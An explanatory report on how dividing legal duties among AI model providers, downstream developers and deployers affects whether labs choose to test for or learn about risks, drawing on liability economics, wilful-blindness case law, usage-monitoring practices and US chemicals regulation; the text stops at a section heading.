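# How splitting legal duties between AI model providers and deployers affects what AI labs choose to know

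## Who makes, supplies and uses an AI model, and what each can see

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text and other data so that it can do many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. Few companies train the most capable models. Most organisations use them through products that other firms sell, so AI laws divide duties among several companies. Some of those duties begin only when a company knows, for example, that its model can help someone make a biological weapon or that a customer is using it for a forbidden purpose. Under such a rule, a company may be better off not finding out. How much it can choose not to know depends on what it could see if it looked, which varies greatly with how it sells its model.

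### One product and three companies

A tool that writes clinical notes, for example, can involve three organizations. The model provider trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. People usually call the largest providers labs. The downstream developer, a smaller software firm, pays for access, writes instructions for the model on how a medical note should look, connects it to a microphone and sells the resulting tool to hospitals. The deployer is a hospital that buys the tool, installs it in its clinics and decides what its doctors may do with it. During a consultation, the tool records the conversation and the model turns the recording into a draft note. The doctor then signs the draft, with or without correcting it.

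This sequence of firms is called the value chain, and real chains are often longer. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes chains in which a cloud company hosts the model, the customer trains it further on data from a specialist supplier, and the finished system calls on outside web services while it runs. Authors also use different names for the roles. "Deployer" here means the hospital, as it does in the EU's AI Act, but some lawyers use the word for the software firm in the middle.

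Knowing what a model can do is different from knowing what customers do with it. In the example, a lab might know that the model invents a drug dose when the recording is unclear, but not that a hospital has started using the notes to decide which patients to call back first. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, think that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how anyone will use them, while the organisations using the models know their own uses but may never hear of the failure modes. This is broadly right, but it overstates what labs know about their models, since Reed and colleagues concede that a firm may be unaware of a risk it has created. It also understates what labs can know about use, since some can see a good deal of what their customers do.

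A lab can test its own model without asking anyone. To learn how the model is used, it has to look at customers' data or question them, and customers can refuse. Establishing some facts takes both testing and information from customers, because a fault may appear only when the model is used with the software firm's instructions in a noisy consulting room.

### What the maker can see in each channel

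If a doctor pastes a conversation into the lab's own chat service, the lab holds both the account and the text. But users send millions of messages a day, which makes them hard to review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the lab Anthropic built to deal with this. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters and discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and another pass removes any summary that still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining titles and summaries, sorted into a hierarchy they can browse.

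Anthropic ran this on a million conversations from its free and Pro chat plans. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them. The method also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to game search engines, which Anthropic could not have detected from any single conversation. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. In Anthropic's own tests, the system recovered the true mix of topics in 19,476 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy, and an audit of 5,000 real ones found no clusters containing private data. The evidence for the privacy protection comes from such tests, not from a mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) attempts to extract private information from summaries of this type. The more important limit for the clinical-notes tool is that Tamkin and colleagues left out business customers, including everyone who reaches the model through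 an API, because they were studying individual use.

The notes company would normally buy access through an API, or application programming interface, a connection that lets its software send text to the model and receive an answer. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs may contain the prompts, the responses and the labels applied by classifiers, which are automatic filters that mark text as, for instance, dangerous. Anyone at the lab who read the notes company's traffic would recognise a medical product within minutes, but could not tell from the traffic whether doctors check the drafts or whether a wrong dose reached a patient.

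Zero data retention removes even that record. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it as not storing customer data after returning the response, except to comply with law or combat misuse. The lab can still screen text while the model processes it. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results under these agreements, and OpenAI retains images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law obliges it to report. But the lab can't go back through old conversations when it discovers a new problem. If it learns in June that the model garbles the names of certain drugs, it has no May transcripts in which to count the errors, and classifiers that weren't designed to catch such errors won't have recorded them.

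A lab can also sell its models through a cloud company. When customers use Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or the version Google manages, Anthropic refers them to the cloud company's data retention rules, because the cloud company processes the data. Microsoft does its own monitoring for abuse of the OpenAI models it hosts. It emails customers when it confirms a problem and can suspend their access. Schnurr points out that customers who buy through a cloud company may have no contract with the lab. The lab may then learn that the notes tool exists only if the cloud company tells it.

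Some customers want to run the model on machines they control. Schnurr mentions hosting on the customer's own premises as one option, and a government agency or a hospital group might also disconnect the machines from the internet. The lab then receives no prompts. It knows what the contract requires the customer to report, and whatever its engineers learn if the customer gives them access.

The maker of an open-weights model publishes the model's trained parameters, which anyone can download and run. The maker may be able to count downloads, but it has no technical means of seeing how the model is used and often no contract under which to ask. IBM, whose main model has open weights, has said that it lacks information from deployers about how much they use its models and for what. Writer, a software company that sells access to its models through an API, has said the same, so the problem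 is not limited to open weights.

Both statements come from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index in which academics score AI companies on what they disclose. The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, partly because the test was harder. Only nine of the hundred questions stayed the same. The companies averaged 25% on data about use and 29% on the model's impact, which includes who its customers are. Anthropic scored 60% on use, OpenAI 20%, and Google and Meta 0%. No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

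These scores measure what companies publish rather than what they know. A company can now earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, so IBM's 80% on use and Writer's 100% may include some credit for information they don't have. The index gives a stronger hint of what companies know about the models themselves. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, while only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues observe that good capability scores sell models and that reporting risks could invite lawsuits. That is conjecture about why companies publish some results and not others, and a company might test for risks without publishing what it finds.

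### What the law counts as knowing

A law that requires the lab to warn its customers once it knows that the model invents drug doses creates a knowledge-triggered duty. A law that requires the lab to test every release for invented doses, whatever it already knows or suspects, creates a duty to investigate. A lab that never runs the test breaks the testing law but still complies with the warning law. How much it gains by not testing depends on what courts accept as knowledge.

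The strictest standard is actual knowledge, which is what the firm knew as shown by evidence such as an email, a test report or a complaint that someone opened. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a firm as knowing because a careful firm would have found it out. The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both. Wilful blindness lies between them, and many courts treat it as equal to actual knowledge.

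The leading American case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), which FindLaw reproduces. The French firm SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. An American company ordered a similar fryer from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer and subsidiary of Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design. When SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known of the patent until it heard about an earlier lawsuit against its American customer.

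The Supreme Court held that this kind of infringement requires knowledge, and that Pentalpha legally had that knowledge because it had blinded itself. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, where a person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, which the Supreme Court found too weak a standard because it required no active effort to avoid knowing. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, denied that wilful blindness is knowledge.

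According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, *Global-Tech* was the first case in which the Court accepted wilful blindness in place of actual knowledge, and the ruling might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. But its effect on AI labs is easy to overrate. A lab that has never tested its model for invented doses would probably not count as wilfully blind, because it has taken no deliberate step to avoid the answer and may have no belief about what the answer would be. A lab would be in serious trouble if its engineers had seen several invented doses and its managers then cancelled the planned test and told staff to stop writing about the matter. Most of the worrying cases look more like the lab that never tested. A constructive knowledge standard does cover that lab, and comes close to a duty to investigate, but someone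 then has to decide, usually after the harm, what a careful lab would have looked for.

### Not knowing for innocent reasons

Strategic ignorance means not acquiring information that one could get at reasonable cost, because having it would bring duties, liability or blame. Much of what labs don't know doesn't fit that definition, often because the information would be too expensive to get. Clio has made it cheap to learn what people talk about. At the price Anthropic gave, summarising a million conversations would cost less than $500. But a lab that knows the topic of a conversation may still not know whether the answer was right. To measure how often the notes tool invents a dose, someone with medical training would have to compare drafts with recordings, and do it again for other specialties and accents.

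Privacy is a weightier reason for labs to know less, at least about how their models are used. Microsoft acknowledges that some customers don't want it to store and review their prompts, and that others have no right to permit it. A hospital could well be in both positions. In 2026 Anthropic told customers that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even where they had zero data retention. Enterprises objected, and on September 2 *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company was backing down. Anthropic now lets eligible customers use zero retention with several of those models for their internal business applications, until it introduces safeguards meant to detect misuse while protecting privacy. Firms that sell products built on the models, as the notes company does, can offer the option to some of their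 own customers on terms they agree with Anthropic. OpenAI has planned a system with similar aims. The episode is evidence against the idea that labs always prefer not to look, since Anthropic wanted the data and its customers objected. It also suggests that a lab will readily give up seeing how customers use its models when sales depend on it.

No one can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Tamkin and colleagues note that tests before release can only find the problems that testers think to look for. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, widen the existing gaps in information between model providers, the firms that build systems on their models, and deployers. An agent may also choose an outside service while it is running, and the service's owner then does not know what system the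 service has become part of. But the difficulty of foreseeing uses excuses labs less than it seems to. Anthropic, for example, offers customers who handle health data a special arrangement under a signed contract. A lab that has signed such a contract cannot plausibly claim that it did not foresee medical use, even if it could not have guessed that a hospital would rank patients by their notes.

Strategic ignorance differs from these cases in motive, which outsiders rarely see directly. The same contract term can serve both a sincere wish for privacy and an unstated wish not to know. The fryer case suggests checking whether a company avoids information selectively. Pentalpha's president had testified that his company did market research and gathered as much information as it could, and the Court compared that with the one fact the company kept from its own lawyer. A similar comparison would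 apply to a lab that studies its customers' traffic closely to decide what to sell them, but objects on grounds of cost or privacy only when the question is harm.

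## Why a firm may gain from not finding out

Outsiders rarely see a company's motives, but they can often work out its incentives if they know what a test costs, what the company would have to do about a bad result, and who pays for the harm if nobody runs the test. The example below was written for this reference and uses invented numbers.

### A worthwhile test that nobody runs

A provider is about to release a model. There is a 20% chance the model has a flaw, and a flawed model will cause harm of 100, which might mean a hundred million dollars. A test costs 2 and always finds the flaw if there is one. A fix costs 30 and prevents all the harm.

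Society does best if the provider tests. Testing costs 2 and the fix, needed one time in five, costs 30, so the provider spends 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 on average. If it neither tests nor applies the fix, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Applying the fix without testing would cost 30 every time to prevent an average harm of 20.

The provider counts only the costs it pays itself. Let s be the share of the harm that it bears through lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, while deployers bear the rest. The provider expects to lose 20s if it doesn't test and 8 if it does, so it tests only if s is above 0.4, meaning that deployers bear less than 60% of the harm.

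Just below that point, a provider that bears between 30% and 40% of the harm would fix a flaw it knew about, because its share of the harm would cost it more than the fix. But it won't pay to look for flaws. It can still truthfully tell the public that it fixes every serious flaw it finds.

Under a purely knowledge-triggered duty, the law requires the provider only to fix any flaw it knows about. A provider that tests still expects to pay 8, while one that doesn't test pays nothing. Even if the test were free, the provider would be better off not testing, because it would still face the expected cost of the fix, which is 6. The duty does some good when the provider learns of a flaw without looking for it, for instance when a hospital complains about an invented dose, but it gives the provider no reason to look.

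A duty to fix what testing reveals can even stop tests that the provider would have run anyway. Suppose the results would also help its engineers and sales staff, and that this help is worth 5. With no duty and no liability, the provider gains 3 by testing. With the duty, it loses 3 on average, because it also has to count the expected cost of the fix. A provider in this position has a reason to prefer tests that measure how well the model works over tests that might reveal something it would have to act on.

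### How much depends on the liability rule

The obvious remedy is to make the provider pay for all the harm. Economists have studied when that works, starting with Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to the summary in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that under strict liability, a company that pays for all the harm it causes will gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. In the example, s is then 1, so the provider compares 20 with 8, as society does, and tests.

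Negligence is less predictable. Shavell considered several versions of the rule and found that the outcome depends on the details, in particular on whether a court looks at the decision to become informed or only at the care the company took. In the example, if the court asks whether the provider acted reasonably given what it knew, a provider that never tested wins, because fixing the model blindly would have cost 30 to avoid an expected harm of 20. If the court asks whether the provider should have tested, the provider loses, because spending 8 would have avoided that expected harm. The provider also loses if the court disregards what it knew and asks only whether this flaw was worth fixing, because the fix would have cost 30 and avoided a harm of 100. So a negligence rule may or may not remove the gain from strategic ignorance, depending on wording that may look like a technicality.

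A negligence rule can also lead a company to investigate too much. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report Kaplow and Shavell's argument that a company escapes all liability if it meets the legal standard of care, so learning how to meet the standard may be worth more to the company than to society. A lab under such a rule might pay for elaborate legal and technical advice about exactly how much testing a court would expect.

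Strict liability leads the provider to test only if victims can prove enough of their cases. If they can prove what caused the harm in only 30% of cases, a provider that is legally liable for all of the harm still expects to pay only 0.3 × 20 = 6 when it doesn't test. That is less than 8, so it doesn't test. To change that, it would have to expect successful claims for more than 40% of the harm, the same threshold as before.

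Insurance can also weaken the incentive to find out. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that information is free, that courts make no mistakes and that insurers can see how much care a customer takes. Even then, a company can do better by staying ignorant. If it doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous, it can buy cover at a price that reflects the average risk. If it investigates first, its costs for cover and precautions may turn out to be high or low, and a risk-averse company may prefer not to find out. But knowing the risk also helps the company choose its precautions, and either effect can be larger. The largest labs can probably bear this uncertainty more easily than the small software firms that build on their models, so the argument seems to fit the small firms better.

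The people who decide whether to test may have even less to lose. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which companies' outside directors had to pay out of their own pockets. But they note that insurers usually renew liability policies each year and can raise the premium after bad losses, so insurance doesn't entirely remove the incentive to be careful.

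### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

A duty to disclose known risks can discourage testing, although telling customers about a risk is cheaper than fixing it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows why this can happen even where companies pay nothing for the harm. In its model, a company doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Buyers know the range of possible harm, but they can't tell whether a silent company has found bad news or has no information.

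In a simple example, a product is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer harm worth 4. There are 40 possible buyers, whose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and production costs nothing. At the best price in each case, the company earns 100 if buyers know the product is harmless, 36 if they know it is harmful, and 64 if they assume average harm.

Under mandatory disclosure, a company that tests earns 100 or 36 with equal chance, an average of 68, while a company that doesn't test earns 64. The test is therefore worth 4, because the company can adjust its price to what buyers now believe. Under voluntary disclosure, a company that tests can announce a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. If buyers still assumed average harm when they heard nothing, it would earn 100 or 64, an average of 82, and the test would be worth 18. But buyers would grow suspicious of silence,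 which would hurt a company that hadn't tested more than one that had, so the test would be worth more than 18.

A company would then run a test that costs 6 if disclosure were voluntary, but not if it were mandatory. Yet under mandatory disclosure, buyers see the result of every test that is run. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, and they couldn't find a simple condition for when each one is. It depends on whether the additional good news that reaches buyers under the voluntary rule outweighs the bad news that companies withhold.

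Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, had already examined the case in which a test is free. Without a disclosure rule, buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something, which pushes the seller to test and publish. With a mandatory rule that buyers trust, they take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, so the seller can stay ignorant without arousing suspicion, and may prefer to. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a free test is always worth running, even with mandatory disclosure, so a disclosure rule discourages only expensive tests. That effect is weaker than in the earlier example, where a duty to fix known flaws made even a free test unattractive.

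The conflict between disclosure and testing would disappear if a regulator could specify exactly the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept this, but doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules on bicycles, for example, make manufacturers test the brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds. They don't require testing with a heavier rider or testing how long the brake cables last. Any set of required tests for a general-purpose model seems likely to have similar gaps, because the model's uses are far harder to list than a bicycle's.

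Strict liability changes a company's incentive to disclose risks. If customers always receive full compensation, they don't care how risky the product is, so disclosure doesn't affect sales. If customers can reduce the risk by being careful, and careless customers lose their right to compensation, the company wants them to know about the risk. A lab that had to pay for every injury from an invented dose would want hospitals to know that the model invents doses, because doctors who knew would check the drafts and the lab would pay for fewer injuries. If the lab were not liable for any of the harm, the main effect of the same warning would be to reduce its sales.

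### When victims have to supply the evidence

The chance of proof, treated as fixed so far, often depends on whether the company has looked. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) used American lawsuits over chemicals and drugs to build a theory of strategic ignorance around this point.

Wagner distinguishes ignorance that nobody can remedy from ignorance that a company could remedy with a reasonable amount of research. Scientists can't feed a suspected poison to people, and showing that a substance causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take an experiment with about six million rodents. But basic animal tests are feasible. She argues that American courts treat both kinds of ignorance alike. They require the victim to produce research showing that the product can cause the injury, even when research is lacking only because the manufacturer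 never did any. Victims and government laboratories seldom have the money or time to do it, so a manufacturer that does no research usually escapes liability, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

The other half of the theory is a "penalty for knowledge". A manufacturer that tests its products may create the evidence that a victim's lawyer needs. Some courts protect a company whose research met the highest standard of its day, but others don't, and victims usually choose where to sue. A company whose research falls slightly short of that standard may lose the protection and have its own studies used against it.

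In a variant of the first example, this effect is strong enough to stop the provider from testing. Suppose that the fix prevents only three-quarters of the harm, so that a fixed model still causes harm of 25, and that the provider is strictly liable. Victims can prove their case 60% of the time. Without a test, the provider expects to pay 0.6 × 20 = 12. With a test, it expects to pay 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 0.6 × 25) = 11, so it tests. If the test leaves a record that lets every victim prove the case, however, the provider expects to pay 2 + 0.2 × (30 + 25) = 13 with a test. The record alone therefore leads it not to test, although testing would still cut society's total cost from 20 to 13.

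Wagner limits the argument to latent harms, those that appear years after exposure and have many possible causes. Victims can much more easily prove an injury that follows at once, or a rare disease that only one substance is likely to cause. Suppose the notes tool from the previous section turns 5 milligrams into 50 and a patient collapses that evening. The hospital has the draft, and the patient's lawyer may need little scientific evidence to show what caused the harm. Wagner's theory fits much better if the tool slightly understates how much pain some patients report, so that doctors treat them less over several years. Those patients may never suspect the error.

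AI is also quicker to test than chemicals, which weakens the immunity. A study of long-term toxicity takes years, while an expert witness could run a thousand recordings through a model in an afternoon and count the errors. But the expert would need the version that the hospital used. Labs update and retire models, so if a lawsuit starts three years after the injury, only the lab may still have that version. The results would also show only that the model tends to make an error, not that it made this error about this patient.

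In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan reaches a conclusion close to Wagner's, but specifically about AI. He expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage the leading developers from investigating the new and poorly understood risks of their models and from disclosing what they find. This especially worries him because society relies heavily on the same companies to discover those risks. Unlike an outside toxicologist, who can buy a chemical to test it, an outside AI researcher may have no access at all to a model that a lab has trained and is using internally.

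Ramakrishnan also maintains that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, so he calls for regulation in advance as well. The economic theory doesn't support a claim this strong. In the first example, strict liability with full proof leads a solvent provider to test. His claim therefore depends on either something that keeps the provider from paying for all the harm or the penalty for knowledge. Both are plausible for frontier AI. The worst harms might exceed what any company could pay, and the cause may be very hard to establish.

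Ramakrishnan treats uncertainty about causes as a separate problem, and open weights make it severe. Suppose criminals use a model to plan an attack. If they used it through a lab's own service, the lab may have records that a court can order it to hand over. If they ran downloaded weights, the only record may be on their own computer, and they can wipe it. Investigators may be unable to tell which model they used. Even if they can, someone other than the original developer may have retrained it to remove its safeguards, and several other downloadable models may have been able to give the same help. All of this makes it harder for a victim to show that one developer's decision made the difference.

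In the example, suppose victims could prove their case 60% of the time against a lab that keeps records, but only 30% of the time against a developer that publishes weights. Publishing weights would then reduce the expected cost of not testing from 12 to 6, which is below the 8 that testing costs. Testing the same model for the same flaw would save money only for the lab that keeps records. Developers have many other reasons to publish weights, so this does not show that any of them does so to avoid lawsuits. Open weights also help victims show what a model can do, since anyone can keep the exact version and test it years later, but victims lose evidence of what the model did.

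### When one company's work replaces another's

A rule can also reduce a provider's safety work even if the rule doesn't apply to the provider. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider that builds a general-purpose AI product and a downstream developer (the paper's "specialist") that adapts it for one market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies agree how to share revenue. The provider then decides how safe to make its model, and the downstream developer decides how much safety to add. Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing.

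Suppose that the product earns revenue of 4b, where b is its final safety, and that each company takes half. Each company's costs are the square of its own effort, so additional effort gets steadily more expensive. If g is the provider's effort, the profits are:

- provider: 2b − g²
- specialist: 2b − (b − g)²

The specialist moves last, so its choice has to be worked out first. Each additional unit of safety earns it 2, and its marginal cost reaches 2 at an effort of 1, so it adds 1 to whatever safety the provider has supplied. The provider foresees this and chooses g to maximize 2(g + 1) − g², which gives g = 1. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3.

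Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's final product to have a safety of at least 1.8, which is below the 2 the companies already reach. The provider can then do no safety work and leave the specialist to supply the whole 1.8. That costs the specialist 3.24 out of its revenue of 3.6, leaving it 0.36, which is still better than earning nothing by dropping out. The provider earns 3.6 instead of 3, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring.

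| Minimum safety level | Provider's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Provider earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the final product only | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 for the final product only | 0.26 | 2.24 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the provider only | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the provider and 2.5 for the final product | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.56 | 3.31 |

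With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the final product makes it less safe. Below 1.5, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. Above 2, the specialist would give up unless the provider did some of the work, so the provider does just enough to keep it in business. A high enough minimum therefore raises safety, but the specialist earns nothing, and reaching 2.5 this way costs the two companies 5.07 in effort, against 3.13 when the provider has a minimum too. "Weak" regulation in the paper's title means a minimum no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, as Laufer explains in Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. Legislators would have trouble knowing that level.

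With minimums for both companies, the product is safer and both earn more than without a rule. They couldn't have achieved this by agreement alone, because once the provider has put in 1.2, the specialist does best by adding 1 and keeping 3.4. The provider then ends up with 2.96, slightly less than it started with. The rule stops the specialist from going back on the bargain. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

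The calculation above fixes the revenue share at half. In the paper, the companies bargain over the share after learning what the regulator requires, and a specialist that expected to keep 0.36 would ask for more. But the result doesn't depend on an equal split. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for this type of model, some weak minimum backfires under any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue. They also work through a case in which the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit. A minimum of 0.49 backfires there, even though the companies would have reached 0.5 without it, and simulations with three other bargaining rules gave the same result. The range of rules that backfire is wider when the provider takes more of the revenue.

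The model is about effort, and everyone in it knows how safe the product is, so applying it to what labs choose to know is an inference. The inference is reasonable because testing is one kind of effort a provider can leave to the next company. The model may understate the loss because it treats the specialist's work as replacing the provider's unit for unit. A notes company can't examine the lab's training data, and fifty specialists that each pay 2 to test for the same flaw will spend 100 on what the lab could have learned for 2. The model may also overstate the loss, because a specialist that finds a flaw can report it to the provider, which then knows about it whether it wanted to or not. Laufer cautions that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

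### People who prefer not to know

These models assume that companies compare costs. But people also avoid information when no law penalises them for having it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked participants to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In the basic version, one option gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave each $5. Of the 19 choosers, 14 (74%) took the equal split.

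In another version, choosers could see that they would get $6 from one option and $5 from the other, but not what the stranger would get. Half the time, the stranger's amounts were the same as before. The other half, they were swapped, so the $6 option was better for both people. Choosers could reveal the stranger's amounts by clicking a button for free, but 14 of the 32 didn't. Among the 16 who faced the original amounts, whether or not they had looked, only 6 (38%) took the equal split. Many people who would have been fair if they had known the stranger's amounts chose not to find out.

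Those are small numbers, but later experiments support them. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of this type covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. About 40% of participants avoided information that was easily available. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them. Vu and colleagues think many participants wanted an excuse that let them keep a good opinion of themselves, though some probably just didn't bother to click.

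A participant deciding alone over a dollar is in a very different position from a lab deciding whether to fund a safety test. A company spreads a decision over many people, which may make it easier for each of them not to ask, but it may also have staff whose job is to ask. So the experiments don't show how often labs avoid information. They do suggest that some people would still be unwilling to look even if every legal penalty for knowledge were removed, and that it matters whether a manager has to request a test result or receives it automatically.

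### Why deployers don't simply pay for the test

An economist might object that the division of legal duties shouldn't matter much, because companies can bargain with each other. In the first example, the provider bears 30% of the harm. If it doesn't test the model, it expects to lose 6 and its deployers expect to lose 14. If it does test, it expects to spend 8. If the deployers pay it 3 to test and fix the model, its net cost falls to 5 and theirs falls to 3. Both sides gain, so a sensible hospital should write the test into its contract.

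This objection is serious, and it is correct under certain conditions. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) describes a model by Hay and Spier (2005) of products whose users injure other people. In that model, making users solely liable gives the best possible result if they can pay for the harm and everyone can observe how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Users then pay more for safer products, which gives the manufacturer a reason to make them. Either condition can easily fail in AI.

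The people harmed may not be parties to the contract. Trading works in the example because the provider and the deployers bear all of the harm between them. If 70% of it falls on patients or strangers who can't successfully sue anyone, the two companies together expect to lose only 6, and no contract between them makes it worthwhile to spend 8 on testing to save 6. Without a contract, the provider tests only if it bears more than 40% of the harm itself. With one, the deployers' share counts towards that 40% too, but harm to anyone else still doesn't.

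Deployers may also be unable to pay. A young software company with assets of 25 can't lose more than 25, even if the law makes it liable for 100. With a 20% chance of a flaw, it expects to lose 5, so it won't pay 8 to avoid that. It would need assets of more than 40 for the payment to be worthwhile. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) covers it. An older Shavell paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts the inability to pay among four factors that should decide between liability and safety rules. Another is the chance that nobody will sue, and both favour rules for a long chain of small AI companies. But a third factor, the difference in what private companies and public authorities know about risks, favours liability, because the labs usually know more than any regulator.

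The hardest problem is that a buyer may be unable to check whether the provider tested the model. Suppose that deployers pay the provider 10 to test its model and fix any flaw, and that the chance of a flaw is one in five. A provider that takes the money and does nothing saves 8. Nobody finds out if there was no flaw, and otherwise the provider can say that its test missed the problem. Deployers know this, so they won't pay. De Chiara and colleagues study this situation, in which others can't see how much an AI developer invests in accuracy. They find that the developer invests only because it may have to pay for harm, so making the operator alone liable removes the developer's reason to improve the system.

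De Chiara and colleagues don't conclude that the developer should always pay, because a user who bears the cost of mistakes has the right incentive to check the AI's answers. If the developer bears it, the user may rely on the AI partly because he can pass on the blame. They favour operator liability only where getting people to check is critical, and they think the balance shifts towards developer liability as the technology becomes more accurate. For the notes tool, making the lab pay for everything might give patients a better model but doctors who no longer read the drafts.

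A warranty avoids some of the difficulty of checking. If the provider promises to pay half of any harm from a flaw, it has its own reason to test, and deployers don't need to watch it. In 2023 Microsoft made a similar promise to protect paying customers if they are sued for copyright infringement over material that its AI software produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. This suits copyright, because the customer receives a lawsuit and can send it on to Microsoft. It would work less well for a missed symptom that no one connects with the software. It also needs a contract with the company that can run the test, which a hospital may not have if it uses open weights or buys through a cloud company.

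Contracts can also protect strategic ignorance. Suppose the law requires the lab and the hospital to act only on flaws they know about, and patients bear the harm from the rest. Testing would cost the lab and the hospital 8 in total, and not testing would cost them nothing. If the lab shared a bad result, the hospital would then have a duty to act on it. The hospital therefore has a reason not to ask for test results, and the lab has a reason not to offer them. A clause that kept such results from the hospital would look much like an ordinary confidentiality clause.

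## Chemicals law in the United States and Europe

For almost twenty years, the United States and the European Union have regulated many of the same chemicals under very different rules about what companies must know. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, mainly required companies to report what they already knew about their chemicals, while REACH, an EU regulation in force since 2007, requires them to find out. Both laws have left records of how companies responded.

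### New chemicals without test data

Under the original TSCA, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before starting production. It had to hand over any health or environmental test results it already had, but it didn't have to run tests. If EPA took no action during the review period, the company could go ahead.

EPA could order tests, but it first had to show that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that large quantities were likely to reach people or the environment. Evidence of risk usually comes from tests, so the agency had the most trouble ordering tests for the chemicals it knew least about. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began in 1979.

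The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies generally don't test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them for review. In 2009, GAO reported that companies were introducing about 700 new chemicals a year and that 85% of their notices contained no health or safety test data. The Environmental Defense Fund also reports that 85% of notices lacked health data, and that more than 95% lacked data on toxicity to wildlife and other organisms.

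EPA made up for the missing test data by comparing each new chemical with tested chemicals of similar structure. This method is reasonable when good comparisons exist, but it relies on someone else having tested the similar chemicals.

These figures don't prove strategic ignorance, because many new chemicals never sell and a company may sensibly put off expensive tests until it knows whether it has a product. But EDF points out that virtually every other developed country required some basic data at the start. Companies paid for the tests where the law required them, so cost at best partly explains why the tests were missing in the United States.

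Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA now has to decide on the risk of each new chemical before anyone can manufacture it, so a company can no longer start just because EPA hasn't responded. If EPA has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical until it has more. It can also order tests it needs for a review without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. Companies still don't have to submit a minimum set of tests, but submitting none has become riskier. Slow reviews probably weaken the incentive to test, since a company that has paid for tests may wait as long as one that hasn't. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that EPA typically met its 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time.

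### Ten thousand late studies

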